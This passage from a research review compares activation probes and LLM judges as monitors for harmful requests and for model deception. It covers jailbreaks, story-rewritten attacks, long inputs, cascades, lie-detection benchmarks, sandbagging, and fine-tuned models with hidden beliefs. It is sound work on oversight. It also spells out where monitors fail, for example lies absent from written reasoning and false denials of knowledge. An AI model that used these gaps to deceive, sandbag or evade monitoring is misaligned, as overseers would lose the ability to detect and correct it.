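| Conversations | Yes | No | 13.51 | 26.25 | 63.32 |
| Long inputs | No | No | 6.06 | 3.03 | 99.13 |
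| Known jailbreaks | No | No | 8.74 | 2.41 | 70.48 |
| Requests rewritten as stories | No | No | 20.65 | 42.46 | 47.56 |

No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The ordinary short requests in the training set come from one Google product, and those in the test set come from another. These test requests are all about coding, but none of the ordinary short requests in the validation set are.

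The selected probe misses fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks than Flash, the judge model, but more attacks in conversations and stories. The ranking of probes and text-based detectors also varied by type of attack in Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out comparison. A story can hide a request in wording unlike anything in the probe's training data, so a judge's broader knowledge may help there. The probe may do worse on conversations because its training set contained only 41 conversations with attacks.

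The researchers combine the nine rates into one weighted error. Their published scores match

error = (50·O + 2·H + 5·M) / 57

where O is the average share of ordinary inputs flagged, H the average share of harmless security inputs flagged, and M the average share of attacks missed. The large weight on O reflects how rare attacks are in real traffic. For Flash, O is 0.5%, H is 16.88% and M is 11.51%, so the error is (25 + 33.76 + 57.54)/57 = 2.04%.

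This number can make a bad monitor look good. The mean-pooled linear probe misses 59% of attacks on average, but its weighted error is only 6.18%. An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the researchers changed it because the resulting miss rates were extremely high. The choice affects the ranking:

| Method | Weighted error, misses count 5 | Weighted error, misses count 1 |
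|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 1.78% |
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 6.18% | 1.63% |

With the lower weight, the selected probe overtakes all three judges. Even the linear probe beats Flash Lite, although it now misses every long attack. This is partly because a probe's threshold can be adjusted when the weights change, while these judges output a fixed written verdict.

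According to one sentence in the paper, a variant of the selected probe outperforms all the language models, but the results table gives that variant a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's and Pro's. The results are also quite uncertain. The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the best validation score, and another 100 could have produced a noticeably different probe. Some test sets are also small. Every error rate for the harmless security conversations is a multiple of 1.64%, which suggests there are only about 61 conversations.

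The judges' prompt was reasonable, since none of eight alternatives reduced both kinds of error. But the judges are Gemini 2.5 models, which newer models have overtaken, so a current judge might do considerably better. The study also includes no text classifier trained on the same examples as the probes, so where the probes beat the judges, their advantage could come from the training examples rather than the activations.

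### Why averaging fails on long inputs

The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99.13% of the attacks in the long inputs, which combine a request with large amounts of code and average more than 900,000 tokens.

Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score +5, and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token request, the mean is (500 − 100)/200 = 2, so a threshold of 0 catches the attack. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the mean is

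(500 − 899,900) / 900,000 ≈ −0.9993

Without the attack it would be −1. The probe still recognises the harmful tokens, but averaging leaves almost no trace of them.

An attention probe has a milder version of this problem. Suppose it gives each attack token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. The attack gets 99.9% of the weight in the 200-token request but only about 10% in the long input. The long input therefore scores 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4, and the probe misses the attack. The actual attention probe, trained only on short texts, missed 87.88% of long attacks.

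Taking the maximum token score avoids the dilution, but a long input has many more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger one, a 200-token request will do so about 0.02% of the time and a 900,000-token input about 59% of the time. One probe that sums the maxima from 20 sets of learned weights caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of harmless long inputs.

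A rolling window is a compromise. The probe averages over every stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average:

score = maxₜ (1/10) · (sₜ₋₉ + … + sₜ)

Here sₜ is the score of token t. The 100-token attack still scores +5 regardless of input length. A stray token scoring 12 among nine scoring −1 gives an average of only 0.3. The selected probe first transforms the activations with a small neural network, then applies this method with attention weights inside each window. Although its training texts were all short, it missed only 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long inputs.

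The selected probe differs from the linear one in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. Kramár and colleagues came closer to isolating it when they trained a linear probe with mean pooling as before, but at test time took the maximum of a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight. The share of long attacks missed fell from 99.13% to 1.73%, so the linear probe's failure came from pooling and not from what it had learned. However, the share of harmless long inputs flagged rose from 0.5% to 13.55%.

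Training on long inputs also works. An attention probe trained that way missed 1.34% of long attacks. Its weighted error was 2.38%, slightly better than the selected probe's 2.64%, but training cost 22 times as much.

### Judges also get worse under shift

Weak judges also miss more attacks when inputs are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. Rewriting the attacks as stories raised the miss rate from 8.58% to 20.65% for Flash and from 16.01% to 33.87% for Pro.

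*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for judges that decide whether a model's answer is harmful. It checks the judgments of four language models fine-tuned for this task, including LlamaGuard 3, against human labels on 6,642 answers. Four chat models produced the answers in response to five prompting methods, from plain harmful requests to automated jailbreaks.

On a version of the data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges' accuracy was often close to 50%, about chance. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. For example, one judge's AUROC on answers from Llama-3.1-8B was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

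These figures exaggerate how unreliable judges are in general, because the researchers saved on labelling by keeping only answers that another judge had already called harmful. People considered 22% of those answers harmful, so the other 78% are that judge's false alarms and may well mislead similar judges. One judge was only 45% accurate even on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests with no jailbreak, which supports this explanation and shows that jailbreaks can't be the whole cause.

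The study is better evidence that judges share each other's mistakes. On answers where the other three judges were all wrong, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%, so adding more judges of the same kind may not help much. The study doesn't test probes, so it can't show whether probes would make different mistakes from the judges.

People can evade both probes and judges by changing their wording, and a fixed test set can't measure how well either would resist this.

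### Cascades

In a cascade, the probe scores every request, and a judge reads only those on which the probe is uncertain. There are two thresholds, t₀ and t₁:

- If the score is at or below t₀, accept the request.
- If it is at or above t₁, flag the request.
- If it is in between, use the judge's verdict.

Suppose the company receives 10,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and sets t₀ = −2 and t₁ = 3. The numbers in this table are made up. The probe's own errors are those it would make with a single threshold at 0.

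| Probe score | Requests | Harmful | Probe's errors | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 or lower | 9,500 | 1 | 1 miss | 19 false alarms |
| Between −2 and 3 | 480 | 7 | 3 misses, 100 false alarms | 1 miss, 3 false alarms |
| 3 or higher | 20 | 12 | 8 false alarms | 2 misses, 5 false alarms |
| Total | 10,000 | 20 | 4 misses, 108 false alarms | 3 misses, 27 false alarms |

The cascade uses the probe's classifications in the top and bottom score ranges and the judge's in the middle one. It makes 2 misses and 11 false alarms, fewer than either method alone. Since it runs the judge on only 4.8% of the requests and the probe takes almost no compute, the cascade uses about 4.8% as much compute as running the judge on everything.

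A cascade can match a judge's accuracy just by saving it from reading easy cases. Beating the judge requires more. The two can differ only on requests that the probe decides, so

cascade's errors − judge's errors = probe's errors − judge's errors, on those requests

In the example, the difference is 9 − 26 = −17. It can be negative only if the probe is right on some requests that the judge gets wrong, so a cascade that beats its judge is evidence that the two make complementary errors.

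Kramár and colleagues report that their probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The best version sends 8% of inputs to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. The improvement is uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers identified the best version from its test results.

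McKenzie and colleagues used a slightly different cascade, sending the judge the requests whose probe scores were closest to the median and then averaging the two scores. A fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B did worse than the probe, but the two together did better than either alone. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, sending only the 40% of requests with scores closest to the median worked as well as sending all of them. However, adding the probe never improved on the best results of a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, and adding a prompted Gemma-3-1B to the probe made its results much worse.

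Routing by the median suits the researchers' test sets, where half of the examples are high-stakes. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, the median request would almost certainly be harmless, and the rule would send the judge easy cases. The researchers don't recommend this rule for real use.

Two text classifiers trained on different data could also correct each other's errors, so complementary errors don't prove that activations contain something a text classifier can't find. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tests this more directly. It compares a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two fine-tuned language models, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of its size. All three learned from similar synthetic conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

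The researchers set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then tested the classifiers on about 7,000 attempts by people to obtain dangerous information. The probe let fewer harmful answers through than the smaller language model and nearly matched the Haiku classifier. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the smaller language model's did. Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores worked better than using either alone or combining the two language models.

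The training data were similar, so differences in training examples are unlikely to explain why the probe makes different errors. The cause might still be that the probe reads a different, larger model, rather than that it reads activations. A fine-tuned classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

### Probes on ordinary traffic

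A detector that scores well on test sets can still raise too many false alarms in daily use. Cunningham and colleagues ran a cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025, without letting it affect users. A linear probe reads every exchange as the model writes its answer, and the Haiku classifier reads those the probe scores above a threshold. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

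The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole cascade would have refused 0.05%. At that threshold, the probe would be unusable if it blocked users by itself, but as a filter it only has to use little compute and miss very few harmful exchanges.

An earlier cascade from the same researchers used a small language model in place of the probe. It refused 0.036% of ordinary traffic, slightly less than the cascade with the probe, but needed about eight times as much computation.

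At the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions close to the forbidden topic more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did. An average over all traffic would hide these false alarms, so a company with many chemists or biologists among its users should measure them separately for those users.

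## Can a probe detect deception in situations it was not trained on?

Probes trained on simple instructed lies often detect lies in other role-play scenarios. They can fail, or give reversed answers, when a model falsely denies knowing something or when fine-tuning has taught it to lie. Text classifiers fine-tuned on particular kinds of lie transfer poorly too. Capable language models prompted to judge the transcript have usually done better on unfamiliar lies, partly because they can check facts or read the tested model's written reasoning.

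### Why lies are hard to label

A person can label a harmful request by reading it, but to label a lie, researchers also need to know that the model believes something other than what it says. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection competition, used a common method to infer what a model believes. Researchers ask the model a question repeatedly without pressure to lie, and if it answers consistently, they treat that answer as its belief. If the model contradicts this belief in another situation, they count the statement as a lie.

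Labels of this kind are noisy. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from open-weight models in 12 settings. When GPT-5 reviewed them with full background information, about 25% of the labels changed. A model can also change its answer by chance, or because a role has changed what it represents as true.

The definition also includes statements that mislead nobody. EleutherAI (2026), a research group that took part in the competition, gives the example of a model that announces it will answer deceptively and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The model contradicts its belief, but it has already told the user that Ankara is in Turkey.

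Labels are even less certain for models fine-tuned to lie. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may still believe it is blue, may have come to believe it is green, or may repeat the claim automatically. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Proving that a model has a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only verify lies that some method already detects.

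Most researchers train probes on instructed lies or role play, where the prompt makes responses easy to label. They then test the probes on situations closer to the ones they care about.

### From instructed lies to insider trading

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with two datasets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contains answers to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic scenarios, including one where the model conceals insider trading and another where it deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations.

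The probe distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still do not consider this good enough for a robust defence against deception.

The reported catch rate was probably too high. Cooney and colleagues replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

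Setting the threshold on ordinary chat also makes the task easier, just as the lack of harmless tool calls did in Fomin's comparison. A probe that detected only the topic of deception could pass this test while flagging nearly every honest answer about insider trading. The high AUROCs show that the probe detected more than the topic, because AUROC measures how well it separates deceptive responses from honest ones.

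In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a similar probe on the same model and used the stricter threshold, allowing the probe to flag 1% of the honest answers in each test dataset. It caught only 32% of the lies. Their datasets also include harder kinds of lie, so the threshold explains only part of the low catch rate.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared the probe with a black-box baseline in which GPT-4o read the transcripts and judged whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o performed about as well as the probe, although the researchers had put more work into refining the probe. The probe's good transfer is therefore not evidence that detecting these lies requires activations.

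### Giving the judge the probe's scores

Two detectors with similar scores may still catch different lies. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) tested whether a judge improves when it is also given the scores from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged responses without the scores in one condition and reasoned about the scores in another. Another method combined Claude's own score with the probe's average score over the response.

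The researchers used five datasets. The first contained role-play scenarios with a motive to lie, the second insider trading, and the third deliberate underperformance on questions about dangerous knowledge. In the fourth, they surrounded deceptive claims with many honest ones. The fifth contained programming solutions, some with a backdoor, that the model had to pass to a supervisor.

Claude generally did better with the probe scores than without them. The clear exception was the backdoored code, where it did better when it ignored them. One possible reason is that a probe trained on spoken lies detects little useful signal when the deception is in a program.

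The gain suggests that the probe and Claude made partly different errors, as the probes and judges for harmful requests did. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and a stronger judge might gain less from the same scores.

The probe trained on contrasting instructions had an average AUROC of 0.94 when the researchers averaged its scores over the whole response. It caught 97% of deceptive responses with a false positive rate of 1% on control data. Reading a single token, such as the "No" after the question "Are you deceptive?", worked less well. The probes were also poor at identifying which statement in a response was deceptive, so they may be better at detecting that the model is being deceptive in general than at detecting a particular false claim.

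### Is the evidence in the prompt or in the answer?

Two test sets in Bajwa and Poesio's October 2026 study help distinguish these possibilities. They trained five deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B with contrasting instructions.

| Test set | Examples | Difference between honest and deceptive versions | Best probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | 54 | Facts in the system prompt | Difference of means, averaged over tokens | 0.992 |
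| Roleplaying | 742 | The model's answer | Logistic regression, averaged over tokens | 0.706 |

In AI Liar, as in the training data, the question and answer are identical in both versions. A probe can succeed if the activations retain information from the system prompt that the situation calls for deception. In Roleplaying, both versions have the same scenario, including the motive to lie, so the probe has to detect whether the model actually lied. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on AI Liar, but none did well on Roleplaying.

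Model size may also matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Bajwa and Poesio consider scale a plausible explanation for the gap, but they tested only one model.

The ranking of probes depends heavily on the test set. With the Roleplaying and AI Liar sets combined, logistic regression averaged over tokens came first, with an AUROC of 0.722, and logistic regression on the last token came last, with 0.571. Roleplaying supplies 93% of the combined examples, so this ranking is a poor guide to results on AI Liar, where the difference of means came first.

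The study has no black-box baseline. On AI Liar, a judge that reads the system prompt would have all the information needed to determine the label. The probe transfers impressively from simple factual statements, scoring 0.992, but such a judge might score just as high.

### False denials of knowledge

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains lies that are less like the usual training data. According to Al Zami and colleagues, it has 72,863 lies and honest answers produced by four open-weight models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of the benchmark's datasets. The probes' training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a separate collection of honest and deceptive answers.

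These are the AUROCs for logistic regression on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The last column is for a probe that the researchers trained on half of each test dataset and tested on the other half, using activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model.

| The model's lie | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Probe trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
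| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that a linear probe can separate lies from honest answers in each dataset. But the probes in that column read the answer to a follow-up question about deception instead of the original response, so the comparison isn't exact. The probes could also be using cues specific to each dataset.

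Neither more flexible probes nor a sparse autoencoder (SAE) solved the transfer problem. On Gemma-2-27B, logistic regression averaged about 0.50 across the four datasets with dense activations and 0.48 with SAE latents.

The scores of 0.14 and 0.13 are far below chance, and Al Zami and colleagues' analysis of Llama-3.3-70B suggests why. On this dataset, 125 of Llama's 139 lies say that it doesn't know the answer, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. A text rule that flags every such denial therefore has a true positive rate of 125/139, or 90%, and an FPR of 135/2,000, or 6.75%. For a rule with only two possible scores,

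AUROC = (1 + true positive rate − FPR) / 2 = 0.916

A probe that gave denials low scores and everything else high scores would have an AUROC of 0.084. The benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 on Llama. It may have learned to treat modest statements such as "I don't know" as honest, which they usually are, but most denials in this dataset are deceptive.

The choice of layer also mattered a great deal. The benchmark's probe used layer 20. A probe trained the same way on layer 40 scored 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. This is another case where the probe ranked answers well but the threshold was unsuitable.

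To test whether the probe detected anything besides the wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the 78 lies and 112 honest denials that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The layer-40 probe's AUROC fell to 0.779. On the same replies, 97.5% of random directions in activation space scored 0.733 or lower, so this is modest evidence that the probe detected whether Llama knew the answer. The questions also differed between the two groups, and the probe may have used those differences.

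An LLM judge can also tell false denials from true ones when their wording is identical, as long as it sees the questions. EleutherAI tested this with 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They followed every question with the same reply, in which the model apologises for not knowing. Three judges distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

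The judges apparently used their own knowledge as a proxy for Gemma's. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could give the correct answer to a question predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.82, even without using the reply. When the researchers compared only questions on which the judge's knowledge was the same, its remaining advantage was indistinguishable from chance.

This proxy is useful, but it should fail when the monitored model has learned something the judge hasn't, or when developers have removed the relevant knowledge from one of them. Al Zami and colleagues report that the judge in Liars' Bench couldn't detect the false denials on the benchmark's hazardous questions. A probe could have an advantage there, but only if it detects the model's knowledge reliably, and an AUROC of 0.779 is too low for that.

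### Probes and judges in a competition

Aletheia's Quest compared probes and black-box detectors on the same lies. In July 2026, 19 teams submitted detectors for Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some of the models had been fine-tuned to lie in different styles. Black-box detectors could question the tested model and use Qwen 3.5 9B as a judge, while white-box detectors could also use the tested model's activations and output probabilities.

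EleutherAI reports results on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The table averages the AUROCs over the three model families.

| Detector | Type | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple LLM judge | Black-box | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Unrelated questions | Black-box | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| EleutherAI's judge | Black-box | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Probe averaged over the response | White-box | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Probe after a follow-up question | White-box | 0.74 | 0.52 |
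| EleutherAI's combined detector | White-box | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The second row uses a method from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). The model answers fixed questions unrelated to the suspected lie, and a small classifier uses the pattern of answers to predict whether the model lied. The method needs no activations, but it did barely better than chance here.

EleutherAI's judge first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrites the reply as a list of factual claims. Finally, it chooses between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, swapping their order the second time. Most of its improvement over the simple judge came on Notus.

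The combined detector did only slightly better, and probes contributed little to its lead. It added the suspect model's own verdict on the transcript, which the researchers obtained by presenting the conversation to the model as someone else's. It used a linear probe only when the transcript contained tool use and the judge had found no factual claim to check.

During the competition, the team trained more than ten probes. Many looked good on development data but fell to chance or below on the leaderboard. The team later ran five on 28 datasets, and every one gave reversed answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset. They conclude that probes detect real signals of lying in particular settings, but the meaning of these signals changes with the context.

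The comparison may overstate how well judges detect lying. Many of the lies in the development data are false statements about familiar facts, such as the capital of Wyoming, so a judge can catch them by fact-checking. A judge that does this would also flag honest mistakes. The comparison may also be uneven because EleutherAI refined its method over a month of leaderboard feedback, while the probes in the table are the organisers' baselines.

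Results on the competition's held-out test data are more favourable to probes. Al Zami and colleagues took a probe trained on contrasting instructions and scored it on eight of the ten test datasets. Its average AUROC of 0.784 would have placed it fifth among the 30 published entries on those datasets. The winning white-box entry used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. A simple probe can be competitive on average even though it fails badly on some kinds of lie.

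### Trained text detectors fail to transfer too

The poor transfer of deception probes could come from a problem with activations or from training on a narrow set of lies, which would affect any detector. Hopkins and colleagues provide evidence for the second explanation. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half of their lie types and testing on the other half.

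| Detector | AUROC, familiar lie types | AUROC, new lie types |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before fine-tuning | 0.60 | Slightly below the fine-tuned detector |
| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |

More varied training data didn't help. Detectors transferred better between situations that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to produce text drawings also worked on models that deliberately played bad chess, since both involve claiming or faking an inability. Training on factual lies didn't transfer to role play.

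Larger models often did better with only a prompt. Qwen3-235B had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and most models did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked about themselves. This result has two weaknesses as evidence for judges. Some system prompts told the model to lie, which makes the label easy to infer from the prompt. GPT-5 also helped set the labels, and another capable language model might share its interpretation of ambiguous cases.

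The study doesn't train probes on the same examples as the fine-tuned text detectors, so its results can't show which performs better. They suggest that replacing activations with text would not by itself fix poor transfer. As with harmful requests, prompted judges seem to do better because they have broad knowledge and don't have to learn the category from a narrow training set.

### Lies learned in training, and judges that read reasoning

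Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared four detectors on prompted lies and on lies learned through fine-tuning. To test the second kind, they built 13 versions of two Qwen models with hidden behaviours. One model, for example, believes that the user is female and uses this in translations, but denies knowing the user's gender. The models write out their reasoning before replying, and the researchers verified the hidden beliefs from this reasoning, which mentions them openly.

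They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Detector | Input | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Written reasoning and answer | 0.82 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations after a follow-up question | 0.65 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | Activations during the response | 0.52 |
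| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes-or-no answers | 0.50 |

On prompted lies, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning had medians between 0.81 and 0.85 on the corresponding original models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies from more capable models. The detectors still failed on lies that came from training.

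In a follow-up test, Cooney and colleagues prompted the original models to keep the same gender secret, instead of fine-tuning them to do so. The "Did you lie?" probe worked well on the prompted models, so fine-tuning itself seems to have caused its failure on the fine-tuned ones. The other probe and the unrelated questions failed on both, which suggests they don't transfer to this kind of secret at all.

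The judge's win depends on the model's written reasoning. In one example, the model writes that it knows the user is female and should deny it. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their method of verifying beliefs favours a judge that reads the reasoning. None of the four detectors is a judge that sees only the final answer, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy the judge would lose without the reasoning. If a model lied without stating the truth in its reasoning, the judge could fail in the cases where an internal readout would be most useful.

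Written reasoning can also help methods that use activations. Al Zami and colleagues used a direction derived from honest and deceptive role play to detect deception in the test data from Aletheia's Quest. Its average AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.799 when they included activations from the model's reasoning. Comparisons between probes and judges should therefore state whether each has access to the reasoning, and test each with and without it.

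### Intent, falsehood or topic?

A probe can score well on a deception dataset by detecting false statements, intent to deceive, or the topic of deception. A probe for false statements should flag a model that says Paris is in Australia because a user asked for an example of a false sentence. A probe for intent to deceive should not flag that answer, but it should flag a true statement chosen to mislead. A probe for the topic of deception should flag an honest discussion of fraud.

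*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues that probes detect intent. It trains probes on factual statements from different subjects and tests them on ten datasets in which models wrote their own honest or deceptive responses. It interprets the results as evidence that the probes don't depend on the statements' content. But a probe could also be independent of the subject if it detected an instruction to be dishonest rather than a model's own plan to mislead someone.

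*Rift* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for a general deception signal. A probe trained on English lies had an average AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Probes also transferred between role-play lies and a bluffing game, and from Qwen to two other model families, although controls for text length gave mixed results across the families. In both the role-play and the game, the prompt tells the model to deceive. The study therefore supports a shared representation of instructed deception, but probes could still fail on false denials or trained secrets.

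Other evidence suggests that probes rely partly on cues in the training texts. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes became fragile when the training data varied too little in style. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) improved transfer by choosing which components of the activations a probe could use. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe sometimes flagged honest confessions of earlier deception, which we would expect if it partly detected the topic of deception.

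The mixture of signals a deception probe detects probably varies with the training data and the model. When models are instructed to lie, the intent to deceive, falsehood and the topic of deception usually occur together, much as truth and compliance did in some of the training data for truth probes. To find out which of these signals a probe uses, researchers need examples that separate them, such as honest confessions, requested falsehoods, and identical denials from models that do and don't know the answer.

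Some deception contains no false statement to label. EleutherAI points out that an agent reporting on a long task can mislead by leaving out a failed test or overstating weak evidence. Current benchmarks mostly test whether a specific claim contradicts a known belief, so good results on them are weak evidence that either probes or judges would catch such a report.

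## What makes a probe transfer better?

When a probe fails on new data, the activations usually still contain the relevant information, but the probe has learned the wrong direction. The most dependable remedy so far is better training data, with examples of every kind of case the probe will be used on. Other ways of correcting the direction have had mixed results. Fomin tried seven standard fixes on probes for malicious prompts, and they did not close the gap. Very few studies check whether the same effort would improve a text classifier just as much.

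### Missing information or the wrong direction?

To find out why a probe fails on new data, researchers can train another probe on some labelled examples of that data and test it on the rest. This second probe is called an oracle because it uses labels that a working monitor wouldn't have. If the oracle does well, the activations contain information that the original probe didn't capture, but if it fails too, that information may be missing from the activations.

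The table applies this test to the earlier worked example, in which an activation has one coordinate for the signal and one for a spurious cue.

| New data | AUROC, original probe | AUROC, oracle | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal intact, cue uninformative | 0.74 | 0.92 | Wrong direction |
| Signal and cue both uninformative | 0.50 | 0.50 | Missing information |
| Signal intact, cue reversed | 0.03 | 0.999 | Wrong direction |

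In the last row, the oracle uses both the signal and the reversed cue. A probe that used only the signal would score 0.92, so an oracle can overstate how well any probe trained on the old data could do.

Real failures mostly resemble the rows with a wrong direction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a standard deception probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 on ten datasets, while oracles reached at least 0.993 on nine of them. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that control robots. Probes trained on familiar scenes had a median R² of −1.32 or −3.33 on altered scenes, depending on which activations they used. Always guessing the average would give an R² of 0. Training probes on the altered scenes restored performance in most cases.

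A successful oracle doesn't prove that the model represents the concept. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Klindt (2026) points out that a linear probe can read a property from any sufficiently rich set of features, even random ones. A failed oracle is also ambiguous, since the information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read. The new data may also be less informative, which is why Garg compares probes with a ceiling.

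Researchers could run the same test on text classifiers. If a text classifier trained on the new data also scored 0.99, the oracle's score would not be evidence that activations have an advantage.

### Restricting the probe to directions that transfer

Yoo and Skapars tried to find the directions a probe should use from its training data. They averaged the layer-15 activations over each of 231 role-play responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 172 of them deceptive. They computed the first 100 principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most. A probe restricted to a few components can't use cues that lie along the others.

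They ran a greedy search to see whether a good subset of components exists. The search starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still come only from the role-play data. The search selected 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset.

The other method uses no labels from the new data. GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component and described how the two groups differed. It then rated from 1 to 10 how useful each component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, so the researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

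| Probe | Use of labels from the new data | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by GPT-5-mini | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by greedy search | To choose components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Oracle on all 100 components | To train the probe | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a task. On a third dataset, where the model denies insider trading when asked again, the original probe already scored 0.874, leaving little room for improvement.

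GPT-5-mini's choice closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search on insider-trading reports, (0.881 − 0.706)/(0.929 − 0.706), and 25% on sandbagging. It closed 76% and 21% of the gap to the probe trained on the new data.

The greedy search helps diagnose poor transfer, but it isn't a practical way to fix it because it needs labels from the target tasks. It used about 200 labelled insider-trading reports and 500 sandbagging examples, and anyone with that many labels could train a probe on them directly.

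Other ways of choosing components did worse. A probe using only the components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than one using the full activations. Yoo and Skapars also tried the components that best separate honest from deceptive responses in the new data. On sandbagging, a probe trained on the role-play data with those components scored below chance, perhaps because some of them indicate deception in one dataset and honesty in the other.

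The descriptions were only a rough guide. GPT-5-mini gave a high rating to a component that contrasts denials with detailed answers, and the greedy search chose it for both datasets in the table. But for both datasets the search also chose a component that GPT-5-mini had rated 3 because it seemed to contrast medical leave with project updates. Kantamneni and colleagues had similar trouble with descriptions of SAE latents.

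The experiment covers one model and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars also used the layer that had transferred best between domains in Ying and colleagues' study, so even the label-free result may depend partly on data like the new datasets.

The most important baseline that Yoo and Skapars did not test is GPT-5-mini itself. If it can identify which contrasts indicate deception, it might do as well or better by classifying the new transcripts directly. They also did not test a word-count classifier with features pruned by a language model.

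### Choosing what to contrast

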